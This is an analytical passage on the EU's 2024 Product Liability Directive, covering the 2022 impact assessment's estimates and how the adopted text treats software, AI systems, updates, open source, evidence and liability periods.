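The Regulatory Scrutiny Board approved the draft with reservations in its opinion, *Impact assessment / Product Liability Directive* (2022), and named two main shortcomings. The draft was unclear about the size of the problem and the reliability of the baseline, and it did not present the net impact of the preferred option. The Board also listed eight points to improve.

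The clearest improvement was to the estimated number of court cases. Officials added Austria, France, Germany and Spain to the Dutch data, but the Austrian, French and German databases mostly cover higher courts. Experts guessed that these databases held about 10% of all cases, so officials scaled up their counts accordingly and then extrapolated to the whole EU by population. The new estimate therefore depends heavily on the experts' 10% figure.

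The estimate of settlements is just as uncertain. Lawyers and industry associations told the contractor that there might be six or seven claims outside court for each one in court. The 2018 evaluation had found about two. Using the evaluation's ratio would cut the upper compensation figure for Option 1b from EUR 22.13 million to about EUR 8.6 million.

The new case data raised the upper compensation total for the preferred option from EUR 52.14 million in the draft to EUR 65.67 million. The insurance estimate, the largest cost to business, did not change, because it is not based on the number of cases.

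Officials did less about the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's other points. The Board had suggested a sensitivity analysis to show how the results change with each assumption. Officials replied that their ranges already covered different scenarios, but those ranges vary the number of cases, the size of payments and the share of premiums due to strict liability, not the assumed percentage rises that separate one option from another. Officials also said that experts and interested parties had validated the assumptions, by which they meant that nobody had challenged the assumptions when officials presented them at a workshop.

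The second main shortcoming remained. Officials added a description of how producers, insurers and victims would each fare but gave no net figure, and the table that should have shown the combined effect left out half the package.

### Small companies and outside criticism

The Board had also asked about companies without insurance, which would pay victims directly. About 21% of producers have no product liability insurance. The Commission left their payments out of the cost estimates to avoid counting the same money twice, and accepted that this might slightly understate the cost. Insurers had suggested in interviews that most uninsured producers make low-risk goods such as clothing.

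According to the 2018 evaluation, 31% of small companies were uninsured, compared with 15% of medium and large ones, and small companies are less able to absorb higher premiums. They are also common in sectors where products can do serious harm. Small and medium-sized enterprises make up 95% of medical equipment manufacturers, for example. Officials expected such firms to benefit from clearer rules because they have less to spend on legal advice, but did not estimate either effect. Only 13 small or medium-sized companies and two of their associations answered the public consultation.

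The Commission rejected special treatment for small producers. Buyers often do not know how large a manufacturer is, and their right to compensation should not depend on it. This is a strong argument against an exemption, but without one, it is more important to estimate the cost to small firms. Cantarelli and Kramer singled out the lack of such an estimate in their generally favourable review, and also noted the limited range of options.

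ECIPE objected more broadly that the assessment did not sufficiently account for the proposed changes, which ECIPE expected to increase legal uncertainty for producers and sellers of technology-intensive goods and services. Officials predicted that clearer definitions would instead make liability easier to foresee. They did not estimate the cost of legal uncertainty, so their figures cannot settle the disagreement.

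## What the 2024 directive kept and changed

The directive adopted in 2024 is close to the assessment's preferred option, Option 1b with Option 2a, but is stricter on manufacturers in several places. People with latent personal injuries have up to 25 years to claim, rather than the 15 chosen in the assessment. Manufacturers also stay responsible for as long as they can update a product.

Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had to agree on the law. In October 2023 two parliamentary committees proposed the amendments listed in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2023), and negotiators reached a compromise by January 2024. Parliament approved the compromise on 12 March 2024 by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions, according to Parltrack's *Liability for defective products*, an online record of the procedure. Parliament and the Council signed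 the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on 23 October 2024, and the Official Journal published it on 18 November.

The table compares the preferred option with the legislative proposal (the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, 2022) and the adopted text (as printed in the Council of the European Union's *Liability for defective products*, 2024). Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding.

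| Subject | Preferred option | Commission's proposal | Adopted directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Safety-relevant software | All software (Art. 4(1)) | All software (Art. 4(1)) |
| Providers of AI systems | Liable as producers of safety-relevant software | Liable as manufacturers (recital 12) | Liable as manufacturers (recital 13) |
| Digital services | Covered if the product needs them to operate | Covered if the product needs them for at least one function and the maker controls them (Art. 4(3)–(4)) | Same test (Arts. 4(3)–(4), 8(1)) |
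| Free and open-source software | No separate rule | Exempt outside commercial activity (recital 13) | Exempt outside commercial activity (Art. 2(2)) |
| Lost data | Material loss covered | Covered, except data for purely professional use (Art. 4(6)(c)) | Covered, except data with any professional use (Art. 6(1)(c)) |
| Psychological harm | Covered if medically diagnosed | Covered if medically recognised (Art. 4(6)(a)) | Covered if medically recognised (Art. 6(1)(a)) |
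| Property damage below EUR 500 | Covered | Covered (Art. 4(6)(b)) | Covered (Art. 6(1)(b)) |
| Disclosure of evidence | By the producer | By the defendant (Art. 8) | By either side (Art. 9) |
| Grounds for presuming a defect | Breach of safety standards, clear malfunction or disproportionate difficulty of proof | Similar, plus failure to disclose evidence (Art. 9) | As proposed, with an easier test in complex cases (Art. 10) |
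| Later-defect defence | Unavailable for software and services under the maker's control | Same, and unavailable for missing safety updates (Art. 10(2)) | Same, and unavailable for substantial modifications under the maker's control (Art. 11(2)) |
| Development risk defence | Kept, with a later test date if the maker keeps control | Kept in every country (Art. 10(1)(e)) | Kept, but countries may make exceptions (Arts. 11(1)(e), 18) |
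| Limit for latent personal injury | 15 years | 15 years (Art. 14(3)) | 25 years (Art. 17(2)) |
| Online platforms | Liable when acting as producer, importer or seller | Also liable in some cases when they only appear to be the supplier (Art. 7(6)) | As proposed (Art. 8(4)) |
| Recovering money from small software suppliers | Under national law | Under national law (Art. 2(3)(b)) | Manufacturers may waive this right by contract (Art. 12(2)) |

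### Software, information and open source

Like the proposal, the adopted directive covers all software and limits claims by listing the types of damage that can be compensated. Recital 13 now expressly includes software as a service, as the European Law Institute had wanted and the parliamentary committees had proposed.

Information is still not a product, so the directive does not apply to the content of an e-book or to source code alone. An AI chatbot is software, and its developer is a manufacturer. But if the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the developer could argue that the harm came from information, as it would from a misprinted handbook. The patient could reply that, under recital 13, software can cause damage "through its execution". The patient's argument seems stronger because the program generates the advice as it runs, but the directive does not settle the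 point.

The committees also wanted courts to consider a software producer's original intent when normally harmless software ends up in a more dangerous product. The final text omits this proposal, which resembled the industry's argument about lack of control over use. However, a component maker has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from its manufacturer's instructions.

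The open-source exemption protects volunteers who contribute code or publish it in an open repository. If a company builds their code into a robot and sells it, the company, not the volunteers, is liable for defects in the code. The exemption does not apply to software supplied for a price, or in exchange for personal data unless the supplier uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability.

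A digital service counts under the directive if the product needs it for even one function, which is a slightly wider test than the assessment's. Examples in recital 17 include a voice assistant and a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge. Internet access does not count, but a product that becomes unsafe when it loses its connection may itself be defective.

### Updates and systems that keep learning

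Both defences now depend on the "manufacturer's control", as defined in Article 4(5). A manufacturer has control over any component, update or modification that it provides, or that someone else provides with its authorisation or consent. It also has control for as long as it can supply updates, directly or through another company.

Under the second part of the adopted definition, a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can send updates. The proposal's definition did not include this part. The committees had suggested a recital under which control would continue only "in so far as" the manufacturer decided to supply updates, so a company could have argued that it gave up control when it ended support.

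Suppose a robotic lawnmower is safe when it goes on sale in 2027, but a 2029 update from its maker stops it responding to its obstacle sensor. The maker cannot use the later-defect defence, because the defect comes from software under its control. The maker can still use the defence if the lawnmower injures someone because a repair shop fitted a blade badly.

The impact assessment proposed making manufacturers liable for unreasonably failing to provide a security update. The adopted directive does not require the failure to be unreasonable. A manufacturer cannot use the defence that a defect arose after the product was placed on the market if the defect results from a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety" that the manufacturer could have supplied. The directive still imposes no duty to issue updates, and a manufacturer is not responsible if the owner never installed an update it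 supplied. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

Harta and Mazzone's question about how long support must last is still unanswered. The maker of an eight-year-old phone can probably still send it updates, so the later-defect defence is unlikely to protect the maker. A case would depend on how secure people are entitled to expect such an old phone to be, and recital 30 allows courts to consider a product's expected lifespan.

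Article 7 requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. Learning can also count as a substantial modification, which starts a new ten-year liability period. Unless safety law sets another threshold, the learning must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must create a new, different or greater hazard. For example, a lawnmower would not be substantially modified by learning only the shape of a garden.

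The new definition of control may limit the development risk defence more than officials had planned. They had tied the test to the date of the maker's latest update. Suppose a company last updates a robot in 2029, researchers discover a new kind of flaw in 2030, and the flaw causes an injury in 2031. The defence would succeed under the assessment's approach but would probably fail under the adopted directive, because the company could still have sent an update in 2031.

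Article 11 is ambiguous about when scientific knowledge should be judged. It refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or" while the manufacturer had control of it, so a company could try to rely on the earlier date. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which supports the stricter reading.

### The robot and the recruitment software

If a household robot strikes a visitor because of a defective add-on from another company, the visitor can now claim against the add-on's maker. The robot's maker is also liable if it authorised or consented to the add-on.

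The Commission's proposal treated a manufacturer as in control of a digital service that it merely recommended. The committees replaced "recommends" with "authorises". The final text, as the Council of the European Union printed it, goes further, since under recital 18 a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit an add-on.

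The robot's maker therefore keeps the later-defect defence if the owner found the module independently, but not if the maker advertised the module as part of the robot. Recital 50 gives the similar example of a television sold as including a video app that the buyer must download from another company's website.

If the robot's maker knew that the module was dangerous and could have blocked it with an update, the visitor could also argue that the maker is liable because a necessary safety update was missing.

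The directive does not close the gap completely. Suppose a hobbyist wrote the module and gave it away as open-source software. The exemption protects the hobbyist, and the robot's maker can use the later-defect defence, so the visitor can claim only under fault-based liability.

If the module's developer is outside the EU, the visitor can't claim against a fulfilment service provider, because nobody stores or ships a download. The visitor may have a claim against an online platform that sold the module, if an average consumer would think that the platform, or a trader under its control, supplied it. The platform can avoid liability by naming a responsible business in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month.

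The job applicant rejected by biased recruitment software still has no claim for discrimination under the directive. Under Recital 24, discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses do not trigger liability "by themselves". An applicant who developed a medically recognised psychological illness could try to claim for personal injury, but few such claims are likely to succeed, because the applicant would have to prove that the software was unsafe in the legal sense and caused the illness.

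### The withdrawn AI liability proposal

The Commission had relied on its separate AI liability proposal to help people such as this applicant. In February 2025, it announced in its work programme for the year that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The parliamentary committees had already removed the reference to the proposal from the product liability text in 2023, and the adopted directive does not mention it.

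The withdrawal does not affect claims for defective AI products, because the directive has its own rules on evidence. Under recital 48, a claimant who argues that proof is excessively difficult does not have to explain how the AI system works.

The directive does not cover discrimination by AI, injuries caused by careless use of a robot, or damage that businesses suffer from AI. These victims must usually prove fault, without the rules on evidence that the European Commission had planned. The Commission had expected those rules to ease the burden of proof "in limited circumstances", so they would not have helped every victim.

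### Proof and lost data

The committees wanted to go further than the Commission in helping claimants. According to Parltrack, their version would have required a claimant in a complex case to show only that a defect or causal link was possible. The final text follows the Commission's proposal and requires the claimant to show that the defect or link is likely.

Parliament and the Council relaxed the test in two other ways. Claimants no longer have to show separately that the product contributed to the damage, and courts can consider reasons other than technical or scientific complexity for finding proof excessively difficult. The second change could help the cyclist whose evidence was lost when a self-driving car's data log burned, because the fire, rather than technical complexity, made proof difficult. In return, defendants gained the right to request evidence from claimants, as the committees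 had proposed.

The committees wanted compensation for data losses only when the loss exceeded EUR 1,000 and the data was not used professionally. The final text includes only the second restriction. If a defective hard drive destroys a contact list that a self-employed person uses for both work and private life, they cannot claim for the list, though they could claim for physical damage to a laptop with the same mixed use. Recital 22 justifies this difference by the risk of too many lawsuits. People also cannot claim for files they can restore for free, for instance from a backup.

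### Longer liability and national exceptions

The 25-year limit is the clearest departure from the assessment, in which officials had rejected even a 20-year limit. If a product sold in 2027 causes a disease that appears in 2045, the patient can claim under the adopted directive but would have been too late under a 15-year limit. A patient whose disease appears in 2055 would be too late under either limit.

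The longer limit will cost more, but the officials' estimates do not show how much more, because Options 2a and 2b both used 15 years.

The proposal would have ended national exceptions to the development risk defence, so that manufacturers faced the same rule across the EU. Article 18 of the directive instead lets countries keep their existing exceptions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg can therefore continue to exclude the defence entirely.

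Countries can also introduce new exceptions for specific categories of products, if the exceptions are proportionate and serve a public interest such as public health. They must notify the Commission and wait up to six months for its opinion, which is not binding. A country could conceivably use this power for certain AI systems.

Of the five options, Option 2b contained the measure closest to Article 18. It would have removed the development risk defence throughout the EU. Article 18 avoids imposing that on every country, but it gives up some of the uniformity the Commission wanted. A person harmed by an undiscoverable defect could be compensated in Finland but not in a country that keeps the defence.

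The directive added a rule for small software suppliers that was not in any of the five options. A manufacturer that builds a supplier's software into its product can agree not to recover compensation from that supplier. The supplier must be a micro or small enterprise, counting any partner or linked companies, when it places the software on the market. The agreement affects only the two businesses, so the victim can still sue either of them.

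This is a better way to protect small firms than an exemption from liability, though its value depends on their bargaining power. It also does not protect a small company that sells its software directly to the public, because there is no manufacturer between the company and the victim.

### When the new rules apply

Member states must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The Commission had proposed giving them 12 months, but Parliament and the Council allowed 24. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person cannot normally rely on the directive against a private company, because directives bind states. Courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

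The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary of the final act, confirms that the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules will continue to apply to products placed on the market before that date, so courts will work with both sets of rules until at least late 2036. Read literally, neither directive covers a product placed on the market on 9 December itself, though courts are unlikely to accept such a gap.

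A software update may bring an older product under the new directive. If a company sold a robot in 2025 and substantially modifies it through an update in 2028, the modified robot counts as newly supplied in 2028 under Recital 40, so the new directive should apply to it. An ordinary security patch would leave the robot under the old rules.

The directive requires countries to publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, and the Commission to create a public database of them. This should provide some of the evidence that officials lacked in 2022. The Commission had proposed publishing final judgments from all courts, but the final text exempts lower courts to limit the administrative burden. This is a significant loss, because higher courts probably decide only a small share of cases and the database will not include settlements either.

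The Commission must evaluate the directive by December 2030 and every five years thereafter. Its reports must cover costs and benefits, the availability of insurance and a comparison with other OECD countries, and under recital 62, it should also explain how it made its calculations. In the assessment, the Commission proposed tracking court cases about digital products, especially claims against software producers, and safety problems caused by missing updates. By December 2030 the new rules will have applied for only four years, so few such cases are likely to have reached a final judgment on appeal.
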